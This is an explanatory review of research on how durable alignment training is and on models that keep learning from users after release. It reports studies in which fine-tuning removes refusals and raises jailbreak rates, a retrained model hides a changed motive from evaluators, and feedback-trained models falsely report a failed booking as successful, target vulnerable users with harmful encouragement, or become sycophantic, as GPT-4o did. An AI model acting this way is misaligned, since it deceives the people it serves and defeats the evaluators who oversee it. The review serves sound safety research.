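Further training can undo the changes that RLHF makes to a model's parameters, and sometimes only a little is needed. Some researchers conclude that feedback training barely changes a model, and want developers to instil values earlier or more firmly. Others want to keep values easy to change, because some of what a model learns will be wrong.

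A user can argue a model out of a behaviour, a developer can weaken it by accident while teaching the model something else, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove it deliberately. Retraining may still remove a behaviour that withstands users' arguments.

### How far into an answer does training reach?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the pretrained models they came from. When asked for something harmful, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The researchers also measured how differently the chat and pretrained models predicted each successive token of harmful answers. The predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens and were similar further into the answer.

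Opening with a refusal prevented most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 69% of the test requests, but to only 2% when the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Qi and colleagues trace this to the examples that models learn from. People who write example answers for training don't write a harmful paragraph and then refuse to continue. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy writes, and a policy that refuses immediately almost never writes the start of a harmful answer. Training therefore does little to change how the policy would continue from such a start. This supports the structure explanation, since richer feedback on the same refusals would not close the gap.

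Refusals this shallow are easy to remove. A few steps of further training on harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%, and the first tokens again changed most. Training on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals extended the effect of safety training deeper into the answer, and also made the models harder to misuse.

Newer work confirms that training can reach further into an answer. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly overall as standard direct preference optimisation, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

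Models may also contain information about harm that their answers don't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer, and that this signal is easiest to read if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even though it has the information needed to stop. In that case the model can already distinguish better from worse, perhaps because of pretraining, but training has not connected this ability to what it writes.

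### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason for fragility, which they call elasticity, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it compactly. A model with limited capacity does best overall by favouring its largest dataset. Their theorem states that when a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the feedback data were 2% of the size of the pretraining data, the fit to the feedback data would worsen on the order of 50 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

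The theorem applies to a model that compresses all the data together, but developers train on feedback last, and recent data often have an outsized influence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each version on answers from another. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

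Second, they trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then trained them on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models that had seen more of the original examples lost their good behaviour faster and levelled off at a worse point. This rebound was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that a small dataset can undo a larger one. It is weaker evidence that pretraining pulls the model back, because training on negative reviews pushes a model towards negative reviews rather than ordinary internet text.

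### What a little later training can change

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers can add documents that describe how a model should behave. The model had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. One copy of the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

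Both copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy then followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time.

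The altered charter model could still recall the charter, and its answers stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the unaltered model's did, so an evaluator who only talked to it would have missed the change.

This result may exaggerate how fragile the original motives were. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so the 164 were the only evidence during fine-tuning about which one the developer wanted. Fine-tuning is supposed to teach a model from such evidence. Still, the experiment is discouraging for developers who hope that early training will protect a model against a few bad examples later.

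The models also followed rules less reliably when they had only read about them. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The benefit shrank when the documents described these clauses without giving examples of anyone following them. These results make it less certain that explanations generalise as well as they did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with Claude, although Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

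Training on harmless material can also weaken safeguards. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models that had finished their safety training were then trained on 60,000 pieces of chemistry teaching material. The jailbreak success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, but stayed at about 2% when the researchers mixed in 3,000 examples from the original training. Some effects of training can last longer than others within the same model. Models that had encountered the desired values from the start of pretraining kept their lead on tests of values, but were no better protected against jailbreaks.

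Some reinforcement learning does seem to last better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data for an OpenAI model with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 separately designed tests, the model did better than one trained on ordinary data with the same amount of computation. When the new conversations were all about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks.

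The researchers then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model that had learned the beneficial traits lost less of its good behaviour than the comparison model. The researchers have not isolated the reason, but both models had been through reinforcement learning, so its effects are not necessarily shallow, and the behaviour it rewards may matter as much as when it happens.

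### Defaults that resist argument

Users often complain of the opposite, that they can't shift a model at all. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave four models 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while monitoring it or halt production to find the source. Park then added pressure to take the less cautious option by mentioning shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors.

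| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the cautious option | Reversed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 10 of 20 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction and feedback training | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

Park measures the change needed for a reversal in terms of KL divergence. If p is the probability that a model starts by choosing the cautious option, reaching an even split requires a divergence of

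½ · log(0.5 / p) + ½ · log(0.5 / (1 − p)).

That is 0.51 for a model that chooses the cautious option 90% of the time, and 1.61 for one that chooses it 99% of the time. The pretrained Llama model averaged only 58% on the dilemmas where it favoured caution, so a small change was enough to reverse that preference.

Training also changed whose interests the model put first. When asked to rank the parties affected by a business decision, the pretrained Llama model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%.

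These results don't conflict with the evidence of fragility, because Park used prompts and did not retrain the models. A company that can only prompt a model may find the model's defaults almost fixed, while someone who can retrain it may be able to change them with a few hundred examples. Resistance to pressure also isn't always a fault. A model that still recommends halting production of contaminated food when the company faces bankruptcy may be showing good judgement, because the bankruptcy doesn't make the food safer. The experiment can't show whether a model weighed the new information and rejected it or ignored it.

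### When faults persist

Training can also entrench bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself across repeated attempts or different versions of a prompt in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. These methods are cheap because they need few or no human labels. Africa and Mani first gave open models deliberate faults, such as confirming whatever answer a user proposed to an arithmetic problem, even when it was wrong. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

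Across all seven, cheating on tests became less common in 63% of 175 runs, but flattery became less common in only 25% of 174. The likely reason is that pressure to be consistent tended to reinforce the flattering answers, which already followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, and to disrupt the cheating, which took many forms.

Flattery rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in pretrained Llama models, but hardly changed in versions that had already had instruction and feedback training. RLHF may therefore protect against this increase, even though it can also teach flattery. Africa and Mani measured how common each fault became but didn't test how hard it would be to remove, so "entrench" is a stronger word than their results justify.

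### Teaching values earlier

If later training mostly adjusts what pretraining built, developers could try to put human judgement into pretraining itself. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to score the pretraining text. The language model learned what text with each score looks like, so developers could later ask it for high-scoring text. The method reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten and satisfied preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback.

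The method was the best of five overall, though *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the work, notes two exceptions. One alternative better resisted attempts to provoke toxic text, and another, which filtered out low-scoring text, did better on a programming test. All five depended on a reward model, so its mistakes would enter pretraining too.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead added stories, articles and other documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the text used to pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model. When choosing between an acceptable action and a harmful one, the model chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model without the extra documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

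Both models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the extra documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model. The advantage lasted through the later training, but unlike Baines and colleagues' conflicting examples, that training did not teach the opposite of what the documents had taught.

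Introducing the documents early mattered less than expected. After later training, models chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time if the documents had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they had appeared only in its final 1%. This is convenient for developers, because revising a short final stage costs far less than repeating pretraining. Even a model that had trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI ended up better than the ordinary model after the same later training.

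The tests used only two-choice questions and small models, and the later training did not include reinforcement learning. The extra documents also failed to protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose going much further, but have not tested the idea. They would rewrite the whole pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I". For example, the model would train on an account of someone reading *Moby Dick* rather than just the book's text. It might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple ideas would come before hard ones. They hope this would connect knowledge and values too closely for later training to separate them.

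Existing models would do the rewriting, and would pass on the values they learned from their own feedback training. If one of them flattered people, a new model trained on its rewrites could learn to flatter from the beginning, and the method is meant to make what the new model learns hard to remove. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way might not adapt easily to a very different role.

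### Socialisation and memory

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization* to ask how long a learned rule should last. An agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Copies of the agent that take the rewarded action reproduce, and the rest die out. In the version they call socialisation, people decide which action earns the reward, and the agent keeps count of their decisions in each kind of situation.

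Suppose people have rewarded the rule h times in some situation, and the agent then moves to a training environment that rewards only completing the task. After n experiences there, an agent that began with no leaning either way breaks the rule with probability

(n + 1) / (h + n + 2).

| Experiences with people (h) | Later experiences until it breaks the rule half the time | Later experiences until a first violation is more likely than not |
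|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Giving an agent a hundred times as much experience with people delays the reversal a hundredfold, but delays the first violation less than tenfold. Developers also run many copies of a model at once. With 100 copies of the most experienced agent, the first violation becomes likely after about four experiences instead of 37.

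All this assumes that the agent never forgets. If each new experience instead counts for 10% of its disposition, seven experiences in the new environment are enough to reverse even the longest socialisation.

Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. What the networks learned depended on the training target. Those that learned to predict which action people would reward came close to matching how often people rewarded each one, provided they kept rehearsing their whole history. Others, which learned to repeat their own successful actions, settled on whichever action people rewarded more often.

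Whether they kept it depended on whether they rehearsed earlier experiences. The predicting networks that rehearsed broke absolute rules 12% of the time after about 21 experiences per situation in the task-only environment. Those that learned only from the latest experience broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four experiences per situation. The researchers propose a similar test on a language model but have not run it. The chemistry experiment gives some reason to expect the same result, since rehearsing a few thousand safety examples was enough to preserve resistance to jailbreaks.

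### The case for easy correction

Rehearsing past experience preserves bad lessons too. When Brennan and colleagues reversed the order, networks that rehearsed their history spent about 14 experiences per situation in the task-only environment before people began to reward good conduct. After about 139 experiences with people, these networks still broke the rules roughly 10% of the time. The forgetful networks recovered much faster. If a developer discovers after training that the raters rewarded flattery, a model that forgets easily would be better.

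In the mathematical model, the extreme case is an absolute prohibition that nothing can change. It prevents every violation, which is ideal if people never want the forbidden action. But if people want it 5% of the time, the agent cannot learn this, and its line dies out after 20 encounters on average. Real developers would probably notice the problem and replace the rule before that happened, if they still could. Anthropic's constitution for Claude protects human oversight for a similar reason.

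Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that current methods mix values into the policy's parameters, so developers can't correct those values without retraining or transfer them to the next model. They want to keep values in a separate component that people can inspect and edit. RLHF has a separate reward model, but they argue that it develops together with the policy and becomes unreliable as the policy changes.

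Their component would learn directly from examples of expert behaviour, without observing the policy, and would give higher scores to behaviour that resembles the examples. Developers would then improve it in a cycle:

1. Software agents search for situations that the component scores wrongly.
2. The system groups similar faults so that a human expert can review many at once.
3. The expert corrects the component, for instance by adding examples or adjusting its scores in one region.
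4. Automated tests check that the correction has not caused new faults, and the expert approves it.

So far there is only a toy demonstration, in a small three-dimensional world. The component wrongly gave a region a high score, and the cycle found and fixed the mistake.

Correcting the component would not correct a policy already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the policy or, as Malomgré and Simoens suggest for some robots, use the component to screen its actions. They also acknowledge that the components that are easiest to edit tend to generalise poorly in complex settings. A score for resembling experts may also penalise a good action that no expert demonstrated, which is a problem because people need judgement most in new cases.

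### Is lasting judgement better judgement?

A behaviour can last whether or not it is good. Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples could weaken either a fair motive or a greedy one. In Brennan and colleagues' networks, rehearsal preserved both good and bad lessons. Making training effects more durable would not improve the judgement that feedback conveys. The fragility of those effects also wouldn't explain why models flatter people as soon as RLHF ends, before later training could have removed what they learned.

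Shallowness can still be a sign of poor judgement. A person who understood why an answer was dangerous would object even halfway through giving it. Training a model to do the same should make its behaviour better and harder to remove. But a person with good judgement also changes their mind when they learn they were wrong, so a model that nothing could change would lack part of what developers are trying to teach.

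Rehearsal, which mixes old safety examples into each new round of training, looks like the most practical compromise at present. It can preserve good behaviour with little extra training, and the developer can drop any example that turns out to be mistaken. It doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who retrains the model can leave the examples out. The argument for making the effects of training hard to remove is therefore strongest for open models. The argument for checking those effects carefully before release is also strongest for open models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

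## What happens when a model keeps learning from people after release?

Rehearsing old examples preserves what a model learned before release, but it doesn't teach the model about mistakes that people discover only by using it. Several proposals would let the model, or the system around it, keep learning during use. All of them also change the feedback used for training, so success would not by itself show whether the problem had been relying on comparisons or ending training at release.

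| Proposal | What would keep changing after release | What replaces comparisons | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from conversations | The model's weights | What users write next | Yes, but only with a model trained on old conversations |
| Assistance games | The assistant's estimate of what a person wants | What the person does | Yes, with 16 people |
| The Digital Apprentice | A store of corrections, and what the agent may do unsupervised | One professional's corrections | No |
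| Learning from experience | The weights and the reward | Measured results, such as exam marks | No |

### Corrections in ordinary conversation

When a chatbot makes a mistake, the user's next message often explains it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1% contained praise. *WildReward* (2026) used a stricter definition of feedback and found no explicit feedback in 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages and negative feedback in 17%. Some complaints were unjustified, for example when a model had rightly refused a request.

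Jin and colleagues' main method turns these corrections into comparisons:

1. The model rewrites an answer that disappointed a user, using the follow-up message as a guide.
2. An existing reward model scores both versions, taking into account a summary of the user's tastes from earlier conversations. The developer discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original.
3. The model learns to prefer the rewrite, by direct preference optimisation.

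An AI judge preferred the answers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to ChatGPT's original answers 32.5% of the time before this training and 52% after it. But a model trained on rewrites made without users' follow-up messages reached 46.3%, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on those messages. In another comparison, leaving out the quality filters cut the gain from 23.4 points to 2.5. The method therefore relies heavily on a conventional reward model to select which user feedback to learn from.

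Ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the trained model to the original about 73% of the time. They were judging other people's conversations, and they didn't compare this model with the one trained without follow-ups. The experiment also tested the new training signal only on a fixed dataset. Users had written their follow-ups in reply to ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a model that keeps updating as people use it.

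Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the reward model. They show the model the user's follow-up and measure how much this changes the probability of each token it had written. The training signal for a token is

log( probability given the conversation and the follow-up / probability given the conversation alone ).

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet, requests a yes or no answer, and complains when the model replies with a full sentence. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 50% to 5%, the signal for that word is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely next time. An unrelated follow-up barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. A single complaint can show which words were at fault, which an ordinary comparison cannot do.

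Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test scored by an AI judge, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it only to 50.7% and slightly lowered performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These gains from real users' messages are small, and the results with simulated users were more striking. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, a smaller model beat its original version more than 85% of the time.

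In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates a model while people use it. A judging model scores each action as good, bad or neutral based on what happens next, and extracts a written hint if the user's reply contains one. The tests used simulated users with fixed tastes, and counted how many sessions passed before the model satisfied a user's preferences without being told them.

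| Method | Sessions needed, three users sharing a model | Sessions needed, one user per model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes, weights unchanged (two products) | 14.5 and 14.9 | 15.1 and 15.1 |

The first three methods all updated the weights during use, so the differences between them come from the signal each learned from. Hints helped when added to scores but were too rare to work well alone. For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes. A developer who only wants a model to remember one person's tastes may not need to retrain it.

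The model also learned something less than judgement. One simulated user, a student, wanted homework that didn't look AI-written. The model satisfied him by dropping bold text and numbered lists, but nothing in his feedback indicated whether it should help him hide the AI's role from his teacher.

Actions can supply feedback too. The method in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains an agent to learn from the customer's next message and to give a higher rank to the product the customer eventually bought. A purchase is a real outcome, but customers can buy the wrong thing, as many did in Liang and colleagues' simulations.

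### Learning what someone wants by helping

An assistance game treats the person and the AI system as two players with the same goal, which only the person knows. The system has to infer the goal from what the person does. It earns reward for reaching the goal rather than for approval, so it has a reason to ask questions, watch for corrections and hold back when unsure.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) tested this in Minecraft. A person and an assistant could both place and remove blocks, but only the person could see the plan of the house. There were more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct action earned 1 point and each incorrect one lost 1, so placing a block with probability p of being correct would earn 2p − 1 points on average. That is 0.4 points at 70% confidence, and below 50% the assistant should not place the block unless doing so would help later.

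A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding how to act. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure like AlphaZero's uses those predictions to plan. The assistant trained with a simulated builder based partly on recordings of five people playing. It then built about 26% of each unfamiliar house and cut the simulated builder's actions from 245 to 179.

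Sixteen people built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the other extra blocks. In RLHF, by contrast, a correction would affect later behaviour only after the developer had collected it and retrained the model.

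But the assistant's weights did not change while people used it. It learned about each person's goal by updating its predictions, and it started over with the next house. Training also relied on a simulator that knew every plan and could score every block. Chatbot developers have no such plan of what a user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large set of tasks, then having one language model play the user and another judge whether the assistant completed each task. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user, but it could still exploit the judge's mistakes.

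The experiment also does not show that assistance games beat RLHF. The researchers compared their assistant only with the imitation stage that comes before RLHF. They left out full RLHF because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step left instead of a step up.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) focuses on when to trust what an agent has learned. Weber and Taneja's company, Pheo, proposes that an agent learn one professional's way of working and gain independence separately for each skill. The agent first observes, then writes drafts that have no effect, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

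After the first step, promotion depends on how often the professional has to correct the agent. The correction rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches of work earlier. For example, an agent whose correction rate has fallen from 20% to 4% could qualify under a 5% limit. A person must also authorise the promotion, and if a reliable quality score exists, enough of the outputs must pass it. The system takes independence away automatically when corrections or unfamiliar cases become too common. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar ladder for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, with automatic demotion if, say, a model upgrade makes performance worse.

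Taken literally, the promotion rule can't promote an agent that never needs correcting, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A more serious problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that corrections also become rarer when the professional stops checking carefully. They recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers notice. That would help with carelessness, but less with mistakes the professional lacks the knowledge to recognise.

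Corrections first go into a searchable memory that guides later answers, and the developer retrains the model only when enough of them have accumulated. Changes to the memory are easy to reverse, which is an advantage over updating the weights after every conversation. But the pilot did not test promotion or demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and an AI judge scored the outputs before any person had reviewed them. Scores rose from 0.72 to 0.96 out of 1 when the system received an organised account of the professional's methods. This is evidence that good instructions help, but it does not show that earned autonomy is safe.

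### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that people limit what an agent can learn when they rate its answers before seeing the consequences, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want agents to learn over months or years from "grounded" rewards, meaning signals from the world itself. A fitness assistant might learn from heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. A person's report that a cake tasted good would also count, since that person has eaten it.

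Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more with a proof checker. It supports the case for checkable rewards but offers little evidence about lifelong streams of experience, because AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, could start again after every failure.

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose two levels of learning. At the lower level, the agent pursues a combination of measurements. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction adjusts that combination. If a fitness assistant pushed someone to exercise through an injury to raise her step count, her complaints would reduce the weight on steps. Their essay contains no experiments. The upper level also still depends on human approval, so an agent could score better by making the user easier to satisfy.

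*the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, is optimistic that developers can curb flagrant lying and cheating in present systems, since they can readily give feedback against both. Its concern is future systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning. Flattery is harder to correct through feedback even now, because users often reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

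OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a failure. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may not have been the main cause.

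User approval also influenced the decision to release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. A bias towards agreeable answers would have affected both the training and the trial, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

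OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day. It had a previous version to restore because it updated the model in separate steps rather than continuously. OpenAI trained each version on a collection of data, tested it and released it, and had issued five major updates in about a year. A model that learned continuously might become more flattering gradually, with no obvious starting point, and restoring an earlier version would also discard anything useful it had learned since.

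### Can a model learn to manipulate its users?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, collecting new conversations with the latest model each time. The model became more harmful over the rounds despite the fresh data.

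In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to encourage users tempted by drugs or violence, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

The model could target a small minority of users. In the therapy setting, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to them while treating almost everyone else properly. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each user gives +1 for the kind of answer they like and −1 for the other kind. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.96 on average, giving everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96, and giving each group what it likes earns 1. Targeting the minority therefore earns slightly more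 than giving everyone good advice, with no loss of reward from the other 98%. Tests on ordinary prompts would probably miss the behaviour, and standard tests of flattery and toxicity often failed to detect it.

Two safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to the subtler tactic of trying to talk users out of the trip.

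The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit users who reward bad behaviour, if they exist. We can't use it to estimate how common they are, because language models played all the users and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. A model has less opportunity to exploit paid raters, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. Learning from users improves the signal because the model learns what each person wants, but it also learns how to influence them from the same information.

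### Preferences that change along the way

Influence can also work slowly, by changing what people want. Suppose someone wants to spend less time online, but after months with a charming assistant she is happy to spend more. The assistant has failed by her original preferences but succeeded by her new ones. Always judging by the original preferences wouldn't solve this, because it would also count against a tutor who taught a reluctant student to love mathematics.

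*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a mathematical framework for cases in which an AI system's actions can change the reward function a person would use to judge those actions. It compares eight natural definitions of what an aligned system should aim for. Each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical, though other definitions might still work. The comparison shows that more frequent feedback isn't enough, because someone also has to decide which changes in people's preferences are legitimate.

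Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) go further and argue that preferences are layered and that interaction, including with AI, keeps reshaping them. If they are right, Liu's objection that models alter the values developers try to measure applies most strongly to a model that learns continuously. The problem is milder in RLHF before release, because raters usually spend little time with each answer and don't come to depend on the model.

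### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Continuous learning can also make a model lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The chemistry material, for example, weakened safeguards against jailbreaks. AssistanceZero's goal predictor tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions.

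A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented most of the decline.

The 2026 work on conversations is more encouraging about forgetting. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 simulated interactions for each. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. Another model quickly reversed its behaviour when a simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions. Small updates can therefore teach a model new preferences without erasing compatible ones, and can replace preferences that no longer apply.

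But a popular chatbot has far more than 1,500 interactions, and the experiment did not test whether a model could still learn after millions. Live training can also become unstable in other ways. When Wang and colleagues removed a limit on how strongly hints could change a model that used software tools, its answers grew so long that half were cut off, compared with a fifth with the limit in place.

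Quick reversal is useful when a user has changed her mind, but it is dangerous when the feedback is malicious, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues warn that hostile users could poison a model with misleading corrections, and that a model trained on one person's conversations may contain private information.

### Which safeguards could work?

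In response to safety concerns, Silver and Sutton argue that a system able to learn can also be corrected. An agent could notice that its behaviour was causing distress and stop, and people could adjust a bad reward before it did much damage. They add that real-world experiments take time, which may limit how fast such systems improve, but concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. Williams and colleagues' results show a weakness in the argument about correction, because the vulnerable users in their simulations expressed approval, not distress.

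OpenAI planned to rely less on users' immediate approval. It said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users in trials liked the model, test specifically for flattery, and take expert testers' impressions more seriously. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice, as in the experiments that collected ratings after the outcome, but not if the model has changed what satisfies them.

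Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, adding principles to the prompt used to interpret a user's follow-up, so that the model could decline to learn from a request to mislead someone. Like Jin and colleagues' filter, this would use judgement the model acquired before release to decide what it may learn afterwards. Some fixed standard seems unavoidable if users can be careless, malicious or easily led, so abandoning static training completely looks unattractive.

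A developer could also check live learning using reviewers the model has had no chance to influence. They would read a sample of conversations, including those with users who seem vulnerable, and see what the model's software did, such as whether a booking failed. If users' approval kept rising while the reviewers' ratings stayed flat or fell, the developer could stop the updates and return to a saved version.
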